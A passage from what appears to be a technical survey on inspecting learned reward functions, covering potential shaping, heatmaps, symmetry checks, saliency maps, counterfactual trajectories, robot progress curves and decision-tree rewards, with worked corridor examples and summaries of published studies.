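The extreme values result from the small change in the floor. If learned rewards must lie between −1 and 1, then x and y differ by at most 2, and changing the probability by 0.01 changes the expected reward by at most 0.02. Limiting the size of the rewards therefore gives some protection against small changes in the dynamics, but much less against large ones. For steps that were impossible before, it only limits how large the error can be.

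The theorem applies to any data that redistribution leaves unchanged, which includes every kind of demonstration discussed so far. It does not apply to noisy comparisons of clips of any length, since these determine the reward for slipping and the reward for arriving separately. Data from a second floor can also help. If we know the expected reward of the move at success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, we have two equations and can solve for x and y. Knowing it at 0.8 and 0.81 is enough in theory, but an error of 0.01 in one of the expected rewards would change our estimate of the difference between x and y by 1.

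Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their result requires allowing the reward to depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and action, there is nothing to redistribute. But such a reward is the same whether the action succeeds or fails. In the original corridor, it gives 1 for going right from cell 4, so if we then put up the barrier, the agent will push against it forever and collect 1 each time. The goal reward depends on the cell entered, so it correctly gives nothing for this.

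A per-cell reward can avoid both problems. On the slippery floor, an agent in cell 5 that goes right stays there whether or not it slips, so redistribution can't change the reward for cell 5. Going right from cell 4 leads to cell 5 or back to cell 4, so the reward for cell 4 can't change either, and the same argument applies to each cell down to cell 1. The reward still distinguishes reaching a cell from trying to reach it. But using a per-cell reward is itself an assumption, and it fails if the demonstrator also cared about how they reached a cell.

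## Drawing a heatmap of the reward and reading it

A reward that depends only on the cell the agent enters is easy to draw, because each cell has one number and each number can become a colour. Most reward models instead output a number for every step, and several steps lead into the same cell. A heatmap, which colours each state by the reward attached to it, has to combine them. The basic procedure is as follows:

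1. List the steps that the environment allows and record the model's reward for each.
2. Assign each step to a cell, either the one the agent leaves or the one it enters.
3. Average the rewards assigned to each cell, either giving all steps equal weight or weighting them by how often some agent takes them.
4. Choose a colour scale and draw the map.

Each of these choices can change which cell looks best.

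### One reward, several pictures

Adding potential shaping to the goal reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged. With a potential of 10 in cell 1 and 0 elsewhere, the shaping changes the reward for only three steps. Entering cell 1 from cell 2 gains 0.9 × 10 = 9, leaving cell 1 loses 10, and staying there loses 1. The last column of the table shows the result of adding the same shaping to the reward that gives 1 at both ends.

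| Step | Goal reward | Shaping | Shaped goal reward | Shaped both-ends reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1→1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1→2 | 0 | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| 2→1 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 4→5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5→5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The other five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Two steps lead into each cell, and the heatmap shows the average of their rewards. Under the shaped goal reward, the steps into cell 1 have rewards of −1 and 9, which average 4, and the steps into cell 2 have rewards of −10 and 0, which average −5. The values for cells 1 to 5 are (4, −5, 0, 0, 1). Cell 1 is the brightest, although the optimal agent moves away from it.

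The agent gains 9 for entering cell 1, then offsets that gain by losing 1 for each step it stays there and 10 when it leaves. The map shows the gain and the losses as if they were separate features of cells 1 and 2.

Other ways of averaging the same reward give different maps:

| Steps averaged | Map of the goal reward | Map of the shaped goal reward |
|---|---|---|
| Into each cell, equal weights | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (4, −5, 0, 0, 1) |
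| Out of each cell, equal weights | (0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5) | (−5.5, 4.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Into each cell, as taken by an optimal agent | (blank, blank, blank, 0, 1) | (blank, blank, blank, 0, 1) |
| Into each cell, as taken by an agent that goes left 10% of the time | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (8, −1, 0, 0, 1) |
| Into each cell, including impossible steps | (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) | (7, −2, −2, −2, −1) |

**Current or entered cell.** If we attach each reward to the agent's current cell, the goal reward looks equally strong in cells 4 and 5, because going right earns 1 from either. Attaching it to the cell entered is better for a reward about reaching places, but makes a reward about actions easy to misread. The left penalty from earlier, which gives −1 for every attempt to go left, has the entered-cell map (−1, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, 0), which looks like a mild preference for cell 5. Its current-cell map is −0.5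 everywhere, which shows no preference between cells, but neither map shows that the penalty is for going left.

**Equal weights or visited steps.** A map drawn from the steps of an optimal agent that starts in cell 3 is clean only because the agent never goes near the shaping. This map would also hide a real error, such as a mistaken reward of 0.5 for cell 1. An agent that goes left 10% of the time does reach cell 1, but nearly always from cell 2, so the average there rises to 8. In the long run, only about one in 7,400 of its steps ends in cell 1, so a log of 10,000 steps would colour that cell based on one or two observations. The map should therefore show the number of steps behind each colour.

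An agent that moves at random takes all ten steps equally often in the long run, which gives the same map as equal weights. In larger environments, random movement may not be enough. Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage for a maze in which the agent has to get around a wall. It matches the true reward except near one distant state, where it is higher than at the goal. Random exploration rarely reached that state, and an expert heading for the goal was even less likely to. A mixture of the two policies exposed the error, because the expert's moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves took it away from the goal.

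**Impossible steps.** The last row of the table assumes that the shaping formula also holds for the 40 steps that can't occur. A neural network's outputs for such steps needn't follow any formula, and *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* warns that learned rewards can be unreliable on steps unlike the training data. Suppose a model has learned the goal reward but outputs 3 for every impossible step into cell 3. Eight of the ten conceivable steps into that cell are impossible, so its average is 2.4, which is higher than the goal's.

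Jenner and colleagues avoid the problem by defining rewards only on allowed steps. Gleave and colleagues include impossible steps because they may become possible in another environment. An inspector can leave impossible steps out of the main map, and draw them separately if the reward is meant for an environment where they might occur.

### Drawing every step

In a small grid, we don't have to average. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, divide each square into four triangles and a circle. Each triangle shows the reward for leaving in that direction, and the circle shows the reward for staying. A corridor cell needs only two halves, one per action. In the shaped corridor, cell 1 then shows −1 and −10, and the left half of cell 2 shows 9, so a reader can see that the agent has to give back the reward it gets for entering cell 1.

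Gleave and colleagues had used the same design for a 3 × 3 grid, with bold labels for the optimal moves. Two of their maps, Sparse and Dense, look unrelated but differ only by shaping and scale. Two others, Path and Cliff, have the same optimal policy if moves never fail, but the optimal policy for Cliff changes if the agent can slip. The agent then takes a penalty of 1 to walk along the top row, because on the middle row it risks a fall with a penalty of 4. So even with a complete picture of the reward, a reader needs the transition probabilities to predict what the agent will do.

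### Choosing the colour scale

If the colour scale runs from the lowest value to the highest, the goal in the map (4, −5, 0, 0, 1) differs from the empty cells beside it by only a ninth of the range. In the map of the unshaped goal reward, the same difference spans the whole range. Clipping the scale at −1 and 1 makes the goal stand out again, but gives cells 1 and 5 the same colour. A scale with a neutral colour at zero makes some cells look good and others bad, even though adding a constant to every reward in an endless task doesn't change the optimal policy.

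Stretching each map to fill the colour range makes it easier to compare models whose outputs differ only in scale. But it also makes outputs that vary between 0.50 and 0.51 look as spread out as outputs that vary between 0 and 1, so the numerical range should be printed beside the map.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) normalises and scales a reward recovered in a gridworld before comparing it with the true reward. The resulting map has high values at the goal and along the optimal path. A new policy trained on the recovered reward follows the same path as the policy trained on the true one, which supports using the recovered reward as a training signal in this gridworld. But neither the rescaling nor the new policy's behaviour can determine whether the high values along the path are only reward shaping.

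### A symmetry check

Shaping can also make a symmetric reward look lopsided. The both-ends reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) makes both ends equally good. Its shaped version has the same optimal policies, but the map of that version is (5, −5, 0, 0, 1), which seems to show a strong preference for the left end.

An inspector can test whether shaping explains the lopsidedness:

1. For every possible step, subtract the reward of the mirrored step. Call the difference D(s, a, s′).
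2. Find the potential Ψ for which γΨ(s′) − Ψ(s) comes closest to D(s, a, s′), by minimising the sum of the squared errors over all the steps.
3. Subtract the fitted shaping from D and look at the remainder.

If the remainder is zero, the reward R and its mirror image R* differ only by shaping. Subtracting half of that shaping from R gives the average of R and R*, which is symmetric, so R is a shaped version of a symmetric reward. Conversely, if R is a symmetric reward plus shaping, mirroring changes only the shaping, so the remainder is zero. If there are several symmetries, the remainder has to be zero for each.

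For the shaped both-ends reward, D is −1 for staying in cell 1, −10 for leaving it and 9 for entering it from cell 2. The values at the other end have the opposite signs. A potential of 10 in cell 1, −10 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere matches all ten differences exactly.

| Reward | Entered-cell map | Largest difference from the mirror image | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both ends, shaped | (5, −5, 0, 0, 1) | 10 | 0 |
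| Goal, shaped | (4, −5, 0, 0, 1) | 10 | 1.03 |
| Lopsided, unshaped | (1, 0, 0, 0.45, 0.95) | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The first two maps are almost identical, but only the first comes from a symmetric reward. In the second row, the best potential accounts for 99% of the squared difference. That doesn't mean the remainder is noise, because shaping can make the difference as large as we like without affecting behaviour. The remainder's effect on returns is a better measure. Under the remainder, always going right returns 9 and always going left returns −9, because the goal reward favours the right end and its mirror image favours the left.

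A learned reward will rarely leave a remainder of exactly zero. If no step has a remainder larger than m, a policy's returns under R and R* differ by at most m / (1 − γ), apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state. In the corridor, this bound is 10m. If the largest remainder is 0.01, the returns differ by at most 0.1, which is small if the relevant returns are around 9.

The third row is the reward that made both directions from cell 3 equally good for the demonstrator. Its optimal actions are symmetric, but its remainder isn't zero, because the preference for cell 4 over cell 2 isn't shaping. As we saw, this preference changes the agent's behaviour when barriers close the end cells. The check therefore detects asymmetries that don't show up in the optimal policy for the original corridor.

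The method is based on a theorem by Jenner and colleagues that any reward function on a finite set of allowed steps splits into shaping and a unique remainder. The remainder has the smallest sum of squares among all the rewards that differ from the original only by shaping. The potential is also unique if the discount factor is below 1 and every state lies on a loop. Weighting some steps more than others changes the size of a nonzero remainder but not whether the remainder is zero. The fit has to use the discount factor that the agent will be trained with, because shaping is harmless only at that value.

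When transitions are random, the check can also allow for successor redistribution. Skalse and Abate show that there is again a single smallest reward with both changes allowed. To find it, we can replace the reward of each step with the expected reward of the action, then fit the expected shaping in the same way. The result then applies only to the transition probabilities used to compute those expectations.

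The check needs the reward for every step, because different rewards can have the same averaged map. For example, an unshaped reward of 5 for entering cell 1, −5 for cell 2, 0 for cells 3 and 4, and 1 for cell 5 has the same map as the shaped both-ends reward. But under the unshaped reward, an agent in cell 3 gets a return of 40 by going left and 9 by going right, so the preference for the left end is real.

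### Simplifying the reward before drawing it

The symmetry check removes only the asymmetric part of the shaping. After we subtract half of the fitted shaping from the shaped both-ends reward, the values on the map are (3, −2.5, 0, −2.5, 3). The map is now symmetric, but cells 2 and 4 still look like places to avoid.

Jenner and Gleave proposed a more general remedy, which is to search for the simplest equivalent reward and draw that one instead. They treat rewards as equivalent if they differ by potential shaping, and look for the potential that minimises a measure of complexity. They tried two kinds of measure:

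- **Sparsity:** the average of f(r) over steps, where r is the reward.
- **Smoothness:** the average of f(r − r_next), where r_next is the reward of the following step.

In both cases f(x) is either |x| or log(1 + |x|). A sparse reward is easy to read because only a few steps matter, and a smooth one is easy to read because the reader can follow the trend. In small grids, each state has its own potential. In larger environments, a neural network trained by gradient descent can represent the potential. The method needs only the reward model's outputs, so the model's internals don't matter.

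In the corridor, minimising the sum of |r| turns the shaped goal reward back into the goal reward. The sum falls from 22 to 2, and no other potential makes it as small.

It works less well on the shaped both-ends reward. The reward (1, 0, 0, 0, 1) has a sum of 4, but an equivalent reward has a sum of only 3.05. The equivalent reward gives −1 for entering cell 3 and about 0.53 for staying in cell 1 or 5. An inspector who saw only this version might conclude that the demonstrator dislikes the middle of the corridor. Jenner and Gleave recommend using several measures and showing the user all the resulting rewards, because no single measure captures what makes a reward easy to understand.

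They first tested the method on two rewards in a 10 × 10 gridworld. Goal gives 1 in a corner square and 0 elsewhere, while Path favours a diagonal route to the goal. They disguised both with shaping based on the distance to the goal, the negative of that distance, and random potentials. The simplified heatmaps were close to the originals, even for Path, which isn't sparse.

Jenner and Gleave then learned rewards for the same two tasks, using simulated demonstrations and preference comparisons. The heatmaps of these rewards stayed hard to read. Simplification tended to make the goal somewhat more visible in the rewards learned from comparisons, but a lot of noise remained. The rewards learned from demonstrations were even further from the originals. They conclude that the learned rewards were probably not just shaped versions of the true ones.

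Their second environment was mountain car, a standard task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. It has infinitely many possible steps, so they plotted the reward over time during five episodes of expert driving. The method made the learned rewards considerably simpler, especially when the simulated preferences had come from a shaped reward, but left some noise. This noise did not appear when they applied the method to shaped versions of the true reward, so it probably reflects real errors in the learned reward. That makes it useful to an inspector, even though it makes the plots harder to read.

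The evidence that simplified rewards are easier to understand comes from looking at the plots. Jenner and Gleave did not test whether people who saw the plots made better predictions about the agent. They also point out that shaping can make training easier or harder. An agent trained on the original reward may therefore learn a different policy from one trained on the simplified version, even though both rewards have the same optimal policies.

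Later work also uses heatmaps to show deliberate shaping. *SLOPE* (2026) draws the shaped reward on a 10 × 10 grid at five points in training. After 10 iterations, only the area around the goal has a high reward. By iteration 100, the reward slopes smoothly across the whole grid from the start to the goal. The goal hasn't moved, so a reader who saw only the last map could mistake shaping that helps the agent find the goal for a preference about the squares along the way.

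### Plotting rewards over time for robots

A robot that sees through a camera has too many possible states to show on a heatmap. Researchers instead plot the reward model's output over a recorded attempt and compare it with the video. Many recent reward models for robots build on vision-language models, networks trained on images and text. These reward models take a video and a written instruction, and often estimate how much of the task is complete on a scale from 0 to 1.

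These plots can show whether a model's progress estimate falls after a setback. In *Robo-Dopamine* (2025), a person moves the target slot while a robot tries to insert a part. The robot misses, the estimated progress drops sharply, and the robot then recovers and completes the insertion. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) marks key events on such curves, including a sharp drop when a robot lets go of a block.

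Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Robometer*, plot a failed, a mediocre and a successful attempt at putting a marker into a pen holder. In the mediocre attempt, their model's estimate rises as the marker approaches the holder and falls when the robot drops it, while the estimate of a competing model, RoboReward, stays high. *SARM2* (2026) makes a similar comparison for folding shorts and cleaning a whiteboard, where a finetuned version of Robometer misses the details. Most of these plots come from the developers of the better-performing model, who could choose which attempts to show.

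*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. One plot shows nine evaluators' progress estimates as a robot tries to put books back on a shelf. After 19.6 seconds the robot knocks the shelf over, and the true progress drops to zero. Five of the nine lower their estimates, but two end with a higher estimate than before the accident.

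A curve that rises steadily during a successful attempt is weak evidence that the model tracks progress, because time passes steadily too. A common score for such curves, value-order correlation, measures how closely the model's estimates correlate with the time of each frame. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues report 0.94 for Robometer on videos from scenes it had not seen. But Liang, Lin and colleagues show that a control that ignores the video and outputs the elapsed time scores a perfect 1. In their tests, RoboReward scored 0.81, yet its estimate fell in only 4% of the intervals in which the robot lost progress. Robometer scored 0.83, and its estimate fell in 26% of them. An inspector should therefore look at attempts in which something goes wrong, preferably after the robot has made progress.

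Flat stretches are also ambiguous, because the robot may be making progress while the curve stays level. *ARS* (2026) examined a model that can output only 11 levels of progress and found that its estimate didn't change in 76.7% of the video segments. Another model's estimate didn't change in 79.5% of them, because the model often repeated an early estimate for later frames.

The vertical axis matters for the same reason as the colour scale. *Event2Reward* (2026) compares models on their original outputs from 0 to 1, without stretching each curve to fill the plot. It describes a model that correctly lowers its estimate after setbacks but whose estimates all fall within a very narrow range. This model would look fine on a stretched axis, but its estimates would barely affect the reward in training with a fixed multiplier for progress.

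How training will use the curve also matters. As Liang, Lin and colleagues note, some methods use the progress estimate as the potential of a shaped reward. With γ = 0.9, an agent whose progress rises from 0.5 to 0.8 then gets 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.22, and it loses 0.08 for each further step at 0.8. Errors in the curve may slow training, but in an endless task they don't change the optimal policy. If training instead uses the progress estimate itself as the reward at every step, errors can change which policy is optimal. Even a correct estimate can then favor stalling if the task ends on success, because an agent that stays at 0.9 forever gets a return of 9, while one that finishes at the next step gets 1.

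Sometimes the video doesn't show enough to judge the task. Liang, Lin and colleagues found that none of the evaluators could report that the decisive view was missing. Even when no camera showed the task, most evaluators that compared two frames at a time reported progress. A smooth curve therefore doesn't imply that the video gave the model any evidence about the task.

Comparing the output with the frames can also reveal errors in a single final score. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for tasks of this kind. The model gave 2 out of 5 to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed, and 5 out of 5 to one that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where the toy was supposed to be.

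Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues use colour differently, to check whether the model's rewards depend on the instruction. They pair each of several videos with each of several instructions and draw the rewards as a grid, with the matching pairs on the diagonal. A model that rewards the right task produces a bright diagonal and pale squares elsewhere. If a video's squares are all equally bright, the model is rewarding that video regardless of the instruction.

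## Testing which features the reward responds to

A heatmap shows how much reward each state gets, but not which parts of the input the reward depends on. Suppose a reward model's input is the corridor drawn as a row of five pixels, x₁ to x₅, with a 1 at the agent's cell and 0 elsewhere. If the model reproduces the goal reward perfectly, it may have learned to output x₅, or 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄, which is 1 whenever none of the first four cells contains the agent. The two formulas agree on every picture with exactly one agent in it, so their heatmaps are identical. But if the agent found a way to leave the picture, the second formula would give it a reward of 1 for every step it stayed away.

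### Gradients, blurring and altered inputs

A gradient saliency map shows the derivative of the reward with respect to each input value. In the example, the derivatives are (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) for the first formula and (−1, −1, −1, −1, 0) for the second, so the map distinguishes the two models, which the heatmap could not. This works because the derivative also covers changes that never occur in the corridor, such as a pixel brightening while the agent stays where it is.

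The derivative measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose a third model outputs 1 / (1 + exp(−20(x₅ − 0.5))), which is almost exactly 1 when the agent is in cell 5 and almost exactly 0 otherwise. When the agent is in cell 5, the derivative with respect to x₅ is only about 0.0009, because the curve is nearly flat there. The map would be almost blank even though this pixel alone determines the reward.

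Occlusion makes larger changes to the image. The inspector blurs one region, records how much the reward changes, and repeats this across the image. Blurring removes information about exactly where an object is and, if the input is several successive frames, about how it is moving. But blurring a blank area leaves it blank, so an occlusion map can miss a model's dependence on a region being empty.

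A counterfactual input is one the inspector builds or alters by hand to test a specific guess. The table shows what the first two formulas output for some pictures of the corridor.

| Picture | x₅ | 1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃ − x₄ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in cell 5 | 1 | 1 |
| No agent | 0 | 1 |
| Agents in cells 1 and 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Agents in all five cells | 1 | −3 |

Michaud and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and counterfactual inputs to test them. Maps are quick to produce but give only a rough overview, while good test inputs take time to construct. To make the maps, they suggest using gradients when individual input values matter on their own, and blurring when the relevant features are larger patches of an image. Several more elaborate methods they tried, including integrated gradients and Shapley values, performed poorly in their setting.

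### A reward for not seeing the goal

Michaud and colleagues believed their study was the first to apply such methods to reward functions. It began with a grid of 11 × 11 greyscale pixels. In each episode, the goal is a block in either the top left or the bottom right corner, chosen at random. The agent gets a reward of 1 when it covers the block and 0 otherwise. The reward model takes the pictures before and after a step as input. The researchers trained it on an expert agent's steps, labelled with the correct rewards. Learning from these labels should be much easier than learning from people, whose answers can be noisy or biased.

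The environment's own code looks up where the goal is in the first picture, then checks whether the agent covers it in the second. A model that worked the same way would depend on both pictures, but the gradients were far larger for the second picture than the first. Michaud and colleagues therefore guessed that the model was using a shortcut. In the training data, the goal disappears exactly when the agent covers it, so a model can predict the reward by outputting 0 if it detects a goal in the second picture and 1 if it does not.

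They tested this with three hand-made steps:

1. **No goal anywhere.** The correct reward is 0, but the model's output was close to 1.
2. **Two goals, with the agent on one of them.** The correct reward is 1, but the output was close to 0.
3. **Many goals, with the agent on one of them.** The correct reward is again 1, but the output was a large negative number.

The first two results match the guess, but the guess was incomplete because it predicts an output of 0 for the third. Michaud and colleagues concluded that the model penalises visible goals rather than rewarding the agent for reaching one.

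They then built an environment with goals in both corners and a reward of 1 for reaching either. The model's outputs were now wrong almost everywhere, at about 0 when the agent was on a goal and slightly negative otherwise. Yet agents trained on these outputs earned almost the same true return as agents trained on the correct reward.

Positive scaling and adding a constant can explain this. If the output is −0.1 away from the goals and 0 on them, it equals the correct reward multiplied by 0.1, minus 0.1. Reaching a goal is still the best thing the agent can do. (The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, since the paper describes the outputs as "slightly negative".)

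The reward model would fail badly in other environments. Michaud and colleagues imagine an object that removes all the goals when the agent touches it. The model would then output about 1 at every step, so an agent trained on it would head for this object and earn a true return of 0. The first hand-made test already shows this fault, but it causes harm only if the agent can produce an image without goals.

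### The score display in Seaquest

The second part of the study used two Atari games, Breakout and Seaquest. The reward is 1 when the player scores a point and 0 otherwise, and the model takes the four latest frames as input. Michaud and colleagues used blurring because the objects in these games cover many pixels.

In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the model was most sensitive to the ball's position. This makes sense because the player can't score while the ball is far from the bricks. In Seaquest, the model was most sensitive to the score display, because the game updates the displayed score in the same frame as the reward. A model can therefore predict the reward by detecting that the digits have changed, without reading them. Breakout updates the display one step too late for this to work.

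When the researchers removed the score from the picture, the Breakout model's output didn't change, while the Seaquest model's became much noisier. This matched the maps, which had indicated that only the Seaquest model depended on the score display. The next table gives the true returns of agents trained with and without the score. All the learned rewards come from models trained with the score visible.

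| Game | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the learned reward | Learned as a share of true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score shown | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score shown | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

The maps were much less useful for predicting these returns. Removing the score also hurt the agents trained on the true reward, so the Seaquest reward model can't account for the whole fall from 712 to 540. Relative to the true reward, that model did better without the feature it depended on most. The paper gives no error bars for these figures, so the differences between the percentages may be due to chance, but the noisy model was clearly still useful.

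Michaud and colleagues conclude that these methods are poorly suited to predicting whether a reward function will work in a new environment, because they treat all changes in output as equally important. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant can change the outputs enormously without affecting the optimal policy. The policy may change a lot, however, if the rewards of the best and second-best states are swapped, even when this changes the outputs very little.

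Potential shaping affects a saliency map the same way it affects a heatmap. With a potential of 10 in cell 1, as in the earlier example, the goal reward becomes x₅′ + 9x₁′ − 10x₁, where primes mark pixels in the picture after the step. The largest derivatives are for the cell 1 pixels, although an optimal agent that starts in cell 3 never goes there. An inspector who can estimate the shaping, for instance with the fitting method from the symmetry check, should subtract it before drawing the map.

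Michaud and colleagues call their methods "conservative" because the methods flag many irrelevant differences along with the major ones. But they warn that the methods aren't guaranteed to reveal faults, so finding no problems could create a false sense of security. For example, a hand-made input tests only for the fault that the inspector had in mind.

### Testing claims about what an agent has learned

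Researchers have used saliency maps on agents' policies for longer than on reward functions, often without testing the resulting explanations experimentally. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) examined 90 papers and found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 of them. Of these claims, 40 proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, but only 3 came with further experimental evidence. Some could not be tested, such as the claim that an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy.

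They recommend writing each claim so that an experiment could refute it. The claim should state that a certain object is salient, that the agent has therefore learned to represent a certain thing, and that this leads to a certain behaviour. One can then change the state of the game and check whether the saliency map and the behaviour change as the claim predicts. Blurring, by contrast, produces images that the game could never display, and a network's output on them may be meaningless. Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry is a particularly clean change because it usually preserves the scene's meaning. Moving the player is less clean, since it may alter several relevant things at once.

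Atrey and colleagues tested three claims on agents that they had trained themselves:

- **The Breakout agent aims at tunnels.** Players of Breakout can open a gap in the wall of bricks and send the ball through it, and the map is bright around this gap. If the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general, the brightness should follow the gap when the bricks move. It became weaker when they shifted the bricks to the left and stronger when they shifted them to the right. Reflecting the bricks, the ball and the paddle together didn't reproduce the pattern on the other side either.
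- **The Amidar agent uses the score as a guide.** Amidar is a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player. The researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. The agent's performance fell by different amounts, but the saliency of the score stayed almost the same. The correlation between the change in saliency and the change in performance was between 0.04 and 0.27.
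- **The Amidar agent watches for nearby enemies.** Enemies had seemed brighter when they were close. Over 1,000 frames, the researchers found no consistent relationship with distance, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect on their saliency.

Changing the score did affect how well the agent played, so the agent wasn't ignoring it, but the saliency map didn't show which changes would matter. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are an exploratory tool. Their experiments concern policies, which output actions, so the numbers don't carry over to reward models. The reflection test still applies, since the symmetry check from the previous section already compares the rewards of mirrored steps. In a symmetric environment, the inspector can run this test without inventing an unrealistic input.

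More recent work mostly supports the warning. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, respond to it by making the maps harder to misread. They add up the saliency of each object's pixels and track these totals on a fixed set of inputs throughout training, so any change in the totals must come from the network. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat important results with other saliency methods, and test how the agents behave. They still hold that saliency totals alone can't establish whether a policy uses a feature.

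One obstacle to checking saliency maps is that nobody knows how a trained network works, so there is no correct map to compare with. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) are trying to provide one in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*. They rebuilt the Atari 2600 console as a differentiable program, so that a saliency map can be checked against a fully known mechanism. Their versions match a reference emulator exactly on all 64 supported games. So far, they have published only a qualitative study of how the joystick affects the screen.

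The most direct recent evidence on reward models comes from *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), which studied two models that score written answers. Such a model computes its reward as a weighted sum of the values in its last layer, so one can calculate how much each component of the network adds to the total. Nadaf compared these contributions with the effect of swapping a component's activity between a preferred and a rejected answer. The rank correlation would be close to 1 if larger contributions meant larger effects, but it averaged −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other. One possible reason is that other components compensate when one changes. This attribution method differs from a saliency map but fails in a similar way, and here it was applied to the reward itself.

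*RewardExplainer* (2026) trains an explainer to name features that a reward model responds to. It checks each explanation by making changes in both directions, such as adding the feature where it is missing and removing it where it is present. It also uses the explanations to find biases and to construct data for correcting them.

### Comparing one course of behaviour with another

Altering a single input can produce a situation that no sequence of actions leads to. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) avoids this by altering what the agent does. It shows users a stretch of recorded behaviour beside an alternative that starts in the same state, with the average reward of each. For example, a car that drives straight gets 4, while one that swerves toward the other lane gets 2. A user might guess that the reward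 function penalises swerving, or getting close to the other lane.

There are many possible alternatives, so Wehner and colleagues score each pair on six criteria:

| Criterion | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Validity | A large difference between the two average rewards |
| Proximity | Similar positions, actions and objects in both |
| Diversity | Differences from the pairs already shown |
| State importance | A starting state where the agent's policy strongly favours some actions |
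| Realisticness | A high reward for the alternative, since a trained agent would be more likely to do it |
| Sparsity | Short stretches of behaviour |

One of their two algorithms searches through possible action sequences from every state in the recording. The other makes the agent deviate from the recording a few times and then lets it follow its usual policy. The search found better pairs by these criteria, with an average score of 1.44 compared with 1.32 for the deviations and 1.10 for random alternatives, but took about 15 seconds per pair instead of 5.

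To test whether the pairs are informative, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network to stand in for a human reader. They used a gridworld in which an agent rescues people from a burning building, with a reward learned from 1,000 expert demonstrations. The network saw 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-made features such as the average distance from an object. It then predicted the average rewards of new stretches of behaviour, and the difference between the two rewards in a pair. It predicted best after training on pairs from the search, and much worse after training on random pairs. Even the highest correlation between predicted and real rewards was only 0.60. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the learned reward was noisy and often differed between apparently similar situations.

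Validity was the criterion most closely associated with informative pairs, and sparsity was hardly associated with them. A person might rank the criteria differently because, unlike a network, a person can't process dozens of features at once.

Shaping can make these comparisons misleading. For example, if the goal reward is shaped with a potential of 10 in cell 1, the walk 3→4→5 earns 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, while 3→2→1 earns 0 and 9, an average of 4.5. The reward therefore appears to favour the left end, although the optimal policy is to go right. An algorithm that weights validity heavily is likely to select pairs like this one, because larger differences score higher on validity.

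Comparing walks with the same start state, end state and number of steps would fix the problem with only a small change to the method, because shaping then adds the same amount to their discounted totals. Suppose each walk turns round at the end and returns to cell 3. Going left then earns 0.9 × 9 − 0.81 × 10 = 0, and going right earns 0.9, the same totals as under the unshaped goal reward. This follows from the shaping formula, but Wehner and colleagues did not test it.

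Their experiments cover one reward function in one environment, with no human participants. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that counterfactual methods in reinforcement learning have so far been limited to simplified environments such as gridworlds and Atari games. Some studies have tested counterfactuals with people, but not for explaining rewards. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025), counterfactual states helped participants identify what in the environment had caused an agent to fail. In a 20-person pilot in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), the explanations participants preferred matched those chosen for proximity only 64% of the time.

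### Decision trees

A decision tree reaches its output through a series of simple questions, so a person can follow each step. For the corridor, the only question needed is whether the agent is in cell 5. The tree outputs 1 if it is and 0 otherwise.

According to Michaud and colleagues, Russell and Santos (2019) fitted a tree to a finished reward function, then ranked the features by how much they matter in a particular state and by how much they matter across all states. Russell and Santos argue that if the two rankings largely agree, one can trust the features as an explanation.

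Michaud and colleagues object that the original reward function may have faults that the simplified copy lacks. For example, the two pixel formulas give the same outputs on every picture with one agent, so a tree fitted only to such pictures will be the same for both and won't show that the second formula rewards an empty picture. Similarly, the earlier faulty reward gives 0.5 for cell 1, but if the inspector fits the tree to recordings that never include that cell, the one-question tree matches the recordings perfectly and omits the mistake. The inspector should therefore fit the tree to varied inputs, then look for inputs on which its output differs from the network's.

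The problem doesn't arise if the tree is the reward model. Bewley, Lawry and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Learning with Trees*, learn trees from people's preferences and find them broadly competitive with neural networks on difficult tasks with many input variables, even when the data are limited or corrupted. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (2023) trains trees by gradient descent, so they can take images as input without hand-made features, and reports that the results are often interpretable. Wehner and colleagues caution that restricting the model to a tree can reduce its performance. A readable tree can also contain potential shaping, so a reader may understand every split and still misjudge which behaviour the tree rewards.

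### Asking a person to check the attributions

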